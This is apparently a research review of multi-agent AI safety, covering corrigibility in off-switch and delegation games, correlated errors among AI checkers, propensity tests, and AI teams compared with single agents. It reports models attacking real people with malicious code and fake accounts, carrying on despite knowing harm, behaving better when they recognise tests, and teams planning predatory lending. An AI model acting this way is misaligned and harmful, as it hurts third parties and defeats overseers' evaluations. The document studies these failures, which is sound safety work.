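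In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) put a single language-model agent into an otherwise ordinary population of about 320 agents. Its only task was to classify its neighbours as similar or different, and its presence did not change the overall course of the simulation. Some of the smaller models they tried could not do even this classification reliably.

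*Social Context Matters*, a working paper, comes closer to testing a model's preferences without a given threshold. It used one model and one board with 50 residents, and varied what the two groups were. Neighbours belonged to the same group in 54% of pairs when the groups differed by income, 68% for red and blue teams, 82% for Black and white families, and 93% for liberals and conservatives. But the prompts differed in more than the names of the groups. Liberal and conservative households were told to consider shared values and the political climate, which encourages them to sort, while the income prompt mentioned property values and local amenities. The paper is also inconsistent about how many runs each figure is based on.

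All such simulations warrant caution. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites a systematic audit in which most reported collective effects in societies of language models disappeared or reversed under proper controls.

### Thresholds among copies

Whether the agents are identical matters much more in Granovetter's model, because his chain reaction needs people with different thresholds. Suppose 100 copies of an AI model all have a threshold of 30, meaning that each acts only once 30 others have. None of them will act unprompted. If a fault makes 29 of them act, the others still won't, but if it makes 30 act, the remaining 70 join at once.

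These copies have two equilibria, one in which nobody acts and one in which everybody does, and they cannot move gradually between them. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) likewise finds that a cascade started by one person stops immediately when too few others have low thresholds. Sameness therefore protects a group against small disturbances, but a large one can still move the whole group from one equilibrium to the other.

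In practice, copies differ more than this, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and each copy may receive different input. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated social networks of 1,000 copies of a small model, Mistral 7B. Each copy was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too. A copy that declined was asked again whenever that number rose.

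Suppose a copy has a 20% chance of sharing each time it is asked. The chance that it shares by the third time is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Some copies will share after one contact does and others only after four or five, so they will appear to have different thresholds. Sharing also varies with the number of contacts. Copies almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had done so, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

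This restored enough variety for sudden cascades to occur. On a network where agents had two contacts on average, a post supporting gun rights reached about 73% of the agents when 1.6% of them shared it at the start. Three other posts spread only gradually on the same network.

Baumann and Starnini also predicted the behavior of a whole population by questioning single agents 200 times for each combination of post, contacts and sharers. From the answers they calculated how far a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to take off. The results of full simulations largely matched these predictions. Researchers can rarely measure people's thresholds this directly, so it may be easier to determine how often cascades happen among AI agents than among people.

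Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because their agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two numbers. Averaging the answers over agents with different numbers of contacts made the predictions inaccurate. Predicting the behavior of agents that remember past exchanges or follow different instructions would require far more extensive measurements.

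## Proofs that safe agents need not form a safe group

A property composes if the whole has it whenever every part does. Several researchers have proved that safety does not compose, so a group of safe agents can be unsafe.

The simplest proofs concern what agents are able to do. If one agent can read a hospital's patient records but cannot send anything outside, and another can send email but cannot read the records, the two can together leak a record that neither could leak alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that checking agents one at a time cannot rule out such cases when a forbidden ability requires two other abilities at once. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion and adds that if the agents belong to different parties, each party's monitor may see only its own agent's part of the work.

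Unlike these proofs, others take the agents' incentives into account. They show that agents that would submit to human control when alone may stop doing so when other agents are present.

### One agent and an off switch

Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let humans correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models it as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action and wants to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

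Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the human knows the true value and always chooses correctly, because she allows the action only when it is good. With such a human, waiting is never worse than acting, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

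People make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not give the toddler an off switch. In their model, an imperfect human approves an action worth *u* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where β measures how irrational the human is. When β is 1, the human approves an action worth 3 about 95% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

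*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows exactly when a robot will wait for such a human. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it waits if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. With σ² and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. A robot that expects the action to be worth 0.4 waits, one that expects 0.6 acts without asking, and one that expects −0.6 switches itself off. The robot defers more when it is less sure of the action's value, so doubling the standard deviation σ raises the limit to 2. It defers less when it doubts the human's judgement, so doubling β lowers the limit to 0.25.

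Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Uncertainty may also not be enough, since *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can have new reasons to disable its off switch when it and the human each see only part of the situation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this problem with a small set of goals that guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of that game.

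### Adding a second agent

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its alternatives. They consider only equilibria in which agents do not choose at random.

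In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the problem with two nations whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. The table gives one nation's payoffs, and the other nation's payoffs mirror them.

| This nation's system | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other system is off, waiting yields 5 and acting yields 4, so each system is individually corrigible. If the other system waits, waiting yields 6 and acting yields 4. But if the other system acts, waiting yields 2 and acting yields 3, because the nation that waits for its officials loses ground to its rival. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both systems wait and one in which both act. The second makes the group incorrigible by the paper's definition.

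Waiting together is still an equilibrium, and both nations prefer it. If *p* is the probability that the other system acts, waiting is worth 6 − 4*p* and acting is worth 4 − *p*, so acting is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. The same two systems would count as corrigible under a looser definition that required only that waiting together be an equilibrium.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) also uses a strict definition, calling a two-agent game corrigible only if its single equilibrium is for both agents to defer to the human. The paper adds that when a game has several equilibria, the outcome in practice probably depends on where the agents start and whether they can learn. A strict definition suits someone who wants a guarantee, since two rivals in a crisis might well suspect each other enough to act. But the table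 does not show that they will, and a hotline that reassured each side might be enough to keep both systems waiting.

### An example with no good equilibrium

The published version of the paper has a different example, in which this objection fails. A firm is deciding whether to run two advertising campaigns, each controlled by its own agent. A marketing manager with β = 1 can stop any campaign whose agent waits for approval. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so the joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of running each campaign alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, both with variance 1.

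Since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait if the other were off. With both present, if the second agent waits, the first expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting. If the second acts, the first expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting, so it acts whatever the second does. The second agent would wait if the first did, but if the first acts, the second expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Both acting is therefore the only equilibrium, although the first agent expects 0.39 and the second 0.40 if both wait.

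In this example, if an agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. If the agent acts, its own campaign is sure to get part of the budget.

Both agents want the firm to profit, so neither has a bad goal. But each favors its own campaign, and in the model it continues to do so even though it knows that the other agent disagrees. One could reasonably call this a fault in the agents, though either agent would wait for approval if tested alone.

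The failure also depends on the manager's mistakes. If she always picked the most profitable option, an agent would do at least as well by waiting as by acting, whatever the other agent did, because waiting only adds to the options she can choose from. A firm could therefore fix this group by improving its oversight, without changing the agents' goals.

### When corrigibility survives

Agrawal and colleagues also proved that any number of individually corrigible agents do form a corrigible group, whatever the shape of their beliefs, if the value of several actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agents' choices then add the same amount to the value of each of an agent's options, so they do not change which option is best.

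In other cases, an agent that expects the other to act should consider how much value its own action would add. Agrawal and colleagues proved that it will wait if and only if this added value passes the single-agent test. For the first advertising agent, the added value is 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂), with a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean exceeds the test's limit, which is 0.16 in this case, so the agent acts.

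Agents that are corrigible individually can stop being so in a group even when the values of their actions come close to adding up. Suppose two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 is individually corrigible, but if the other agent acts, the value its action would add rises to 0.55 and it no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues therefore describe the additive result as "knife-edge". They report similar failures under several other rules for combining values and regard such failures as the norm.

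The guarantee is fragile, but many groups may be less so. An agent that expected 0.2 from its own action would still wait after the same change, since 0.35 is within the limit. The definition also counts a group as incorrigible if its agents prefer to switch themselves off, which is hardly a loss of human control. In one of the two sets of beliefs the paper maps for the 40/60 split, no equilibrium has an agent acting without permission, and the failures there are cases where agents switch themselves off or have no stable pair of choices.

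The model has a single overseer and agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate and do not learn from each other. Agrawal and colleagues expect that communication could help agents settle on waiting, but could also let them mislead each other. They expect several overseers with different interests to make the problem harder.

### Delegation games

People want more from their agents than corrigibility. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) asked how well principals do overall when each delegates its choices to its own agent. In their example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a seafront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car alone on it and 3 to each car if both take it. The seafront road is worth 2 to a car alone on it and nothing to either car if both take it.

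Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If only one took it, that car would get 6 and the other 2, for an average of 4. If the passengers value the journeys exactly as their cars do, both cars are perfectly aligned and make no mistakes, yet they average 3 when they could average 4.

Sourbut and colleagues measure four things that can go wrong:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match those of its principal, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.
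- Individual capability is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome the agents manage to close, for instance through promises or communication.

Agents that are each perfectly aligned and capable can still leave their principals with almost nothing. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose each principal gets 0.995 if both agents cooperate and 0.005 if both defect. If only one defects, its principal gets 1 and the other principal gets 0. Each agent serves its principal best by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each principal gets 0.005 instead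 of 0.995.

Sourbut and colleagues used a traveller's dilemma to prove that giving agents almost the same preferences does not solve the problem either. In a common version of this game, two players each claim an amount between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower amount, but the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant gets 2 less. If both claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99 instead. The other then does better by claiming 98, and so on until both claim 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, but the only equilibrium is almost the worst outcome for both.

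The paper also limits how badly things can go. In slightly simplified notation, the principals' average loss, compared with the best they could get, is at most

*M* + *r*[(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *C*)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*.

*M* comes from misalignment between agents and their principals, and is zero without it. *w*\* is the best average the agents could reach for themselves, *w*₀ is their worst equilibrium, and *w*ₑ is the worst they might reach if they also make individual mistakes. *C* is their collective capability, and *r* converts their payoffs to the principals' scale. *R* accounts for the possibility that agents together give some principals' interests too much weight.

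For the two cars, *M* and *R* are zero, *r* is 1, *w*\* is 4, and both *w*₀ and *w*ₑ are 3. The loss is therefore at most 1 − *C*, which is 1 if the cars cannot coordinate at all and 0 if they coordinate perfectly. Even with perfect coordination, the average of 4 is below the 6 that each passenger would like, because they cannot both have the motorway to themselves. A second bound relates this remaining gap to collective alignment.

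Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. Sufficiency follows partly from their definition of collective capability, which they measure by the welfare the agents actually reach. The bound is therefore more useful for sorting losses by cause than for predicting whether a new group will cooperate. They also found capability much harder to estimate than alignment, and their method for estimating it requires observing the agents both alone and together.

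### Correlated failure

Agents can also fail as a group without strategy or conflict, by making the same mistakes. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of the faults in a piece of software. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a fault only 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still misses 10%.

The share that both checkers miss is 1% + φ × 9%, where φ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. An operator who has tested each checker properly may still be wrong to expect that both will miss only 1%.

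Measured correlations are often high. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed (φ = 0.916). Two checkers with that correlation would both miss about 9.2% of faults. Using a different model for the second agent lowered the correlation, but using a model from a different company made no further difference.

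Using different models as checkers only partly prevents shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. At that level, two checkers would both miss about 4.5% of faults.

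Kohli converted this correlation, φ, into a number of independent votes with the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges. Nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above about 2.6. Some items were hard for people too, but that explained only a small part of the panel's poor accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less severe case, in which ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

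Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer who reduces each checker's mistakes could therefore also make a second checker less useful as a safeguard.

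Shared errors do not always make a group worse. Some jobs succeed only when two agents both get their part right. If each agent is right 90% of the time, such a job succeeds 81% of the time when their errors are independent and 90% of the time when they fail on the same jobs. The effect of shared errors depends on whether the second agent checks the first one's work or does another part of the job.

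An operator who doesn't know how agents' failures are correlated can guarantee very little about the system. If a job has four stages that are each 75% reliable, it succeeds about 32% of the time when the stages fail independently, but every job fails if no two stages fail on the same job. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest reliability consistent with how often agents succeeded together in tests. In one four-stage system, adding more of these joint measurements raised the reliability they could guarantee from about 25% to 41%.

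## Tests of single models, and the dispute over character and situation

Formal models take agents' dispositions as given. To find out what real AI models are disposed to do, researchers put one model at a time into an artificial situation and record how often it misbehaves. A high rate may mean that something is wrong with the model, or that the situation would have led most models to misbehave. Psychologists argued for decades about the same problem in interpreting people's behavior.

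### The debate in psychology

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed research on how well personality predicts behaviour. If honesty is a broad trait, for example, people who are honest in one situation should usually be honest in others. Mischel found that correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between personality scores and behaviour, rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.4. He concluded that the idea of broad traits was untenable, with the possible exception of intelligence.

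A correlation of 0.3 is weak but still useful. Suppose half the students in a class cheat on a test and half cheat at a game. If the correlation is 0.3, a student who cheated on the test has a 65% chance of cheating at the game, and a student who didn't has a 35% chance.

Some psychologists took Mischel's figures to mean that situations mostly determine behaviour. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) checked this by converting the results of famous experiments on situations into correlations. These included Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which he told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. The effects of situations were also about 0.3 to 0.4. They had seemed larger partly because researchers studying situations and researchers studying personality reported their results in different units.

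Seymour Epstein argued that behaviour on a single occasion is a poor measure of a person. If behaviour on any two occasions has a correlation of *r*, the average over *n* occasions has a reliability of *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Reliability here means the expected correlation between that average and the average over another *n* occasions. When *r* is 0.3, ten occasions give a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81. A person can therefore seem erratic from day to day and still have a steady tendency over many days. But the average is much less useful for predicting what the person will do on a particular day.

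Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995) later suggested that the variation in a person's behaviour across situations follows a stable pattern. One child may become aggressive when other children tease him but not when an adult scolds him, while another child does the opposite. The two could be equally aggressive on average, but anyone who knew these "if this, then that" patterns could predict when each would become aggressive. Most personality researchers now accept that behaviour depends on both the person and the situation.

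### Two models in two situations

Suppose researchers give two AI models the same task, sometimes under deadline pressure and sometimes not, and record how often each model breaks a rule.

| | Calm | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% |

Researchers who tested both models only under pressure would find a gap of 50 percentage points and blame model A. If they tested only model A, they would see its rate rise by 55 points under pressure and blame the deadline. If they tested both models only in calm conditions, they would find no difference and might conclude that either was safe to use.

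Model A's 60% rate under pressure depends on both the model and the situation. The two models behave equally well in calm conditions, and pressure adds only five points to model B's rate. If pressure had the same effect on both models, model A's rate would rise to 10%. The other 50 points are an interaction effect, the part of a result that depends on the combination of model and situation. Those points can't meaningfully be divided between the two, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the match or the petrol caused more of a fire.

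Model A's misconduct, like the fire, can still be prevented in two ways. The developer could retrain the model to behave like model B, which would lower its misconduct rate under pressure to 10%, or users could remove the pressure, which would lower the rate to 5%. People often overlook the second option because they tend to explain conduct by character, a habit psychologists call the fundamental attribution error.

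Averaging over many runs, as Epstein recommended, can hide an interaction between model and situation. If 95% of runs are calm and the rest apply pressure, model A breaks the rule in 7.75% of all runs and model B in 5.25%. These averages look similar, although one model is six times as likely as the other to break the rule under pressure.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, found interactions like this in real models. They placed 23 models in 11 simulated office settings that each gave the model a chance to do something its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended replacing it. They varied 12 features of these settings independently over 628,653 runs. Some features affected most models in the same way. Stating a goal for the model, or setting up a conflict between its goals and people's, made misconduct more common in 92% of the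 cases where it had a clear effect. But adding irrelevant material to the setting made misconduct more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, and made almost no difference to Google's.

They compared odds instead of percentage points because they considered a rise from 1% to 5% more significant than one from 50% to 54%. This choice can decide whether there seems to be an interaction. Pressure roughly doubles the odds that model B breaks the rule, which raises its rate by five points. A rise from 33% to 50% would change the odds by about as much, but the rate would rise by 17 points. Model A passes the test on either measure, since its odds rise more than 28-fold.

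The absolute rates in such experiments are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the first versions of these settings typically produced no misconduct and Järviniemi and Makins's team changed them until some appeared. Such changes can also distort comparisons. If researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the rate of misconduct will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they stopped adjusting when the rate happened to be high. The team reduced this problem by using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models when adjusting the settings.

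### How consistent language models are

Many studies of language models' character use questionnaires written for people. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven of these questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The answers were reproducible enough to identify the model, though they also varied with the language and the prompt.

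Answers can be reproducible without reflecting a trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) separated traits from a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Personality questionnaires often include pairs of opposed statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might rate the first 4 and the second 2. A model that rates both 4 shows only a tendency to agree. Half the difference between the two ratings gives the trait's distance from the middle of the scale, and the distance of their average from the middle gives the bias. The anxious person is one point above the middle on anxiety and has no bias, while the model is at the middle on anxiety and has a bias of one point. A questionnaire containing only the first statement would give them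 the same anxiety score.

Among almost 21,000 people, those who agreed more with statements of anxiety tended to agree less with the opposite statements (a correlation of −0.82). Among 56 models, those that agreed more with one set tended to agree more with the other as well (+0.68). Across five broad personality traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. More capable models tended to have less bias, but still had some. A model's questionnaire score is therefore likely to be a poor measure of its character, even if the model gives the same answers every time.

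Behaviour is a better guide than models' accounts of themselves, which often do not match it. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that self-reports were related to behaviour in the direction expected from people in only about half of cases, roughly what chance would give. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that broad personality scores did not predict what 11 models did in tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it better, with an average correlation of 0.40 when the model answered them in the same conversation as the test. Such questions predict people's behaviour about as well, but the model could see its earlier answers, and for most models the correlation largely disappeared when the questions and the test were in separate conversations.

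Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether the behaviour itself recurred from one conversation to the next. Implicit bias, meaning stereotyped associations between words, recurred almost perfectly. Honesty recurred in part, and sycophancy did not recur. So whether a model has a stable character depends on the behaviour, and a developer who has shown that a model is consistent in one behaviour cannot assume it is consistent in others.

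Small changes in a situation can greatly affect a model's behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models under pressure use tools they should avoid. Changing the tools' names, which does not change what the tools do, raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini used them from 15.8% to 59.3%. This increase is about as large as the effect of pressure on the imaginary model A. However, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that a model asked about the same situation repeatedly tends to choose the same action. A model can therefore seem consistent in a test but behave quite differently in a situation that a person would consider equivalent.

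Some evidence suggests that models contain something like traits. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, found a pattern of activity inside a small language model for each of five personality traits. They identified each pattern by comparing opposite reactions to the same event, such as agreeable and disagreeable ones. Strengthening or weakening these patterns shifted the model's choices in the expected direction across a separate set of situations. This shows that a single internal change can affect behaviour in many settings, but not that the model behaves consistently when nobody is adjusting it.

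### Replaying an incident

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to separate the effects of the model from those of the situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

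The counts suggest that the model mattered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Mythos 5, out of its 43 attempts (21%). That leaves one such run in the other models' 79 attempts (about 1%). But the situation mattered too, since no model could have reached the maintainer without internet access. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI acknowledged that its choices in designing the test had to some degree enabled the behaviour.

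During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. If this was only a mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. AISI tested this and described the work in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and the accompanying technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). AISI took the model's own summary of its work just before the attack, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. It tested nine different numbers of statements, with 25 trials for each.

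About four of the added statements were enough for Mythos 5 to say more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16 statements, it carried on with the attack in every trial. Most of the other models the researchers tested also continued in some trials despite saying, when asked, that real people would be harmed. A questionnaire would not have revealed this problem, because the models gave the right answers.

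The situation could still change Mythos 5's behaviour. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials, though that is still a lot for an explicit ban. In Mischel and Shoda's terms, the model had a stable pattern of carrying on if it learned that the target was real, but usually stopping if it was told to. The researchers note that such rules normally appear in instructions from a user or operator, not in a summary, so the rate might be different in ordinary use.

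The researchers suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, which here means reasoning towards a conclusion that let it finish the task. The model often treated weak evidence as proof that the maintainer was simulated, such as signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many real programmers use. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because less capable Anthropic models made such errors less often, and all the errors the researchers catalogued favoured continuing the task. They think training may have rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they could not check because they had no access to the training.

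### Comparing models across scenarios

One incident cannot show how a model behaves in general, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 different simulated exercises. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Anthropic models | Rate | OpenAI models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
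| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

Since every model faced the same scenarios, the differences must come from the models or from how each model interacts with this kind of scenario. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but OpenAI's newer models attacked more, so newer models are not safer in general. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the OpenAI trend in September.

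Models with equal rates can also have different dispositions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but when they held back, Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly about harm or the limits of the exercise, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore act against an easier target when Opus 5.5 would not. The researchers could see this difference only because they had the models' written reasoning, which may not always reflect what drives a decision.

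### Reruns and recognised tests

Researchers can restart a model from exactly the same state as often as they like and change one sentence between runs, which lets them measure the effect of a situation directly. Psychologists can't put a person in the same situation twice, because the person remembers the first time, so Mischel and Epstein had to infer the effect from loosely comparable occasions.

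Even many reruns leave some uncertainty. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but a model with a true attack rate of 1% would also make none in 300 independent runs about 5% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the runs were three repeats of the same 100 scenarios. A model in wide use may also face far more situations than any test includes. If it misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks and carried out a million tasks a day, it would misbehave 100 times a day.

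A more serious difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never attacks in those, but attacks in 60% of the rest. Its measured attack rate would be 6%, a tenth of its rate when it does not suspect a test. Repeating the test would only measure the 6% more precisely. People also behave better when they know they are being watched, but psychologists can often observe them outside tests, whereas much of what a developer knows about a new model comes from tests.

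The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is hard to interpret because they considered the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI's researchers say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on the explanation.

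A model can also look worse than it is when it recognises a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. AISI's researchers recommend taking misconduct seriously even when a model says its surroundings are not real, because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated.

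More realistic tests may help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a set-up that the models they tested could not reliably tell apart from real use. But such realism may be harder to achieve as models improve. In other tests of models including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI found that every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked to.

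### From one model to a group

Tests of single models can show that a model has a harmful disposition, what conditions bring it out, and whether another model would do better in the same position. The replays showed all three for Mythos 5, which makes it hard to blame the incident on the test's design alone, even though a better design would have prevented it.

These tests cannot measure what happens in a group, because each agent's situation includes other agents, which respond to what it does. Suppose every agent in a large group works alongside five others, and comes under pressure whenever at least one of those five broke a rule in the previous round. No agent is under pressure in the first round. If all the agents run on model A, 5% of them break a rule in that round. This puts about 23% of agents under pressure in the second round, and the overall rate of rule-breaking rises to 17%.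 It reaches 39% in the third round and settles at about 59%. In a group running on model B, it settles at about 6%. A test without pressure would have given a rate of 5% for either model.

A researcher who had also tested the models under pressure could have predicted this, much as Baumann and Starnini used single agents' answers to predict how posts would spread. But the prediction also requires knowing how the agents affect each other, which no test of one agent reveals. This example makes a simple assumption about that effect. In a real codebase or market, people may not know which situations the agents will create for one another until the agents are working together, and a test can include only the situations its designers thought of.

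Even a perfect test of each model would not reveal some group failures, because no agent misbehaves in them. For example, each of the two driving models that blocked the ambulance would have passed any number of tests among drivers who shared its convention.

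## Experiments comparing one agent with a team built from the same model

Researchers can study the effect of a group more directly by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of agents that all run on the same model as that agent, then comparing the results. Shen and colleagues made this comparison on 12 tasks in which making more money conflicts with behaving well. They call a team an AI organisation if its agents have different roles, communicate and work towards one goal. Unlike the agents in the job queue, these agents have no competing interests.

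### A consultancy and a software team

In ten of the tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits from consumer loans. Each task resembles a real case in which a US federal agency acted against a company. The bank task resembles the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. In the AI consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other over several rounds, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent got the same request and a list of the roles, and had to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing its own proposal.

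In the other two tasks, a software team had to build a program. The first program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more views. The second had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divided the work, and coding agents wrote the parts and approved each other's code.

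AI graders scored each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics score was based on eight principles adapted from Claude's constitution, such as respect for privacy and freedom from discrimination. To score the software, the researchers ran the finished programs on new data and counted views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis. They then converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

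With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics. Shen and colleagues report that, for the bank, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, many of whom were poor, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team planned to seek out customers in low-income areas and offer them refinancing that would keep them in debt longer, and its plan included paperwork to defend this to regulators.

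Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, on the scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from refusals, which score very well on ethics and were more common among single agents. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a plan to expand a social media app, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41.

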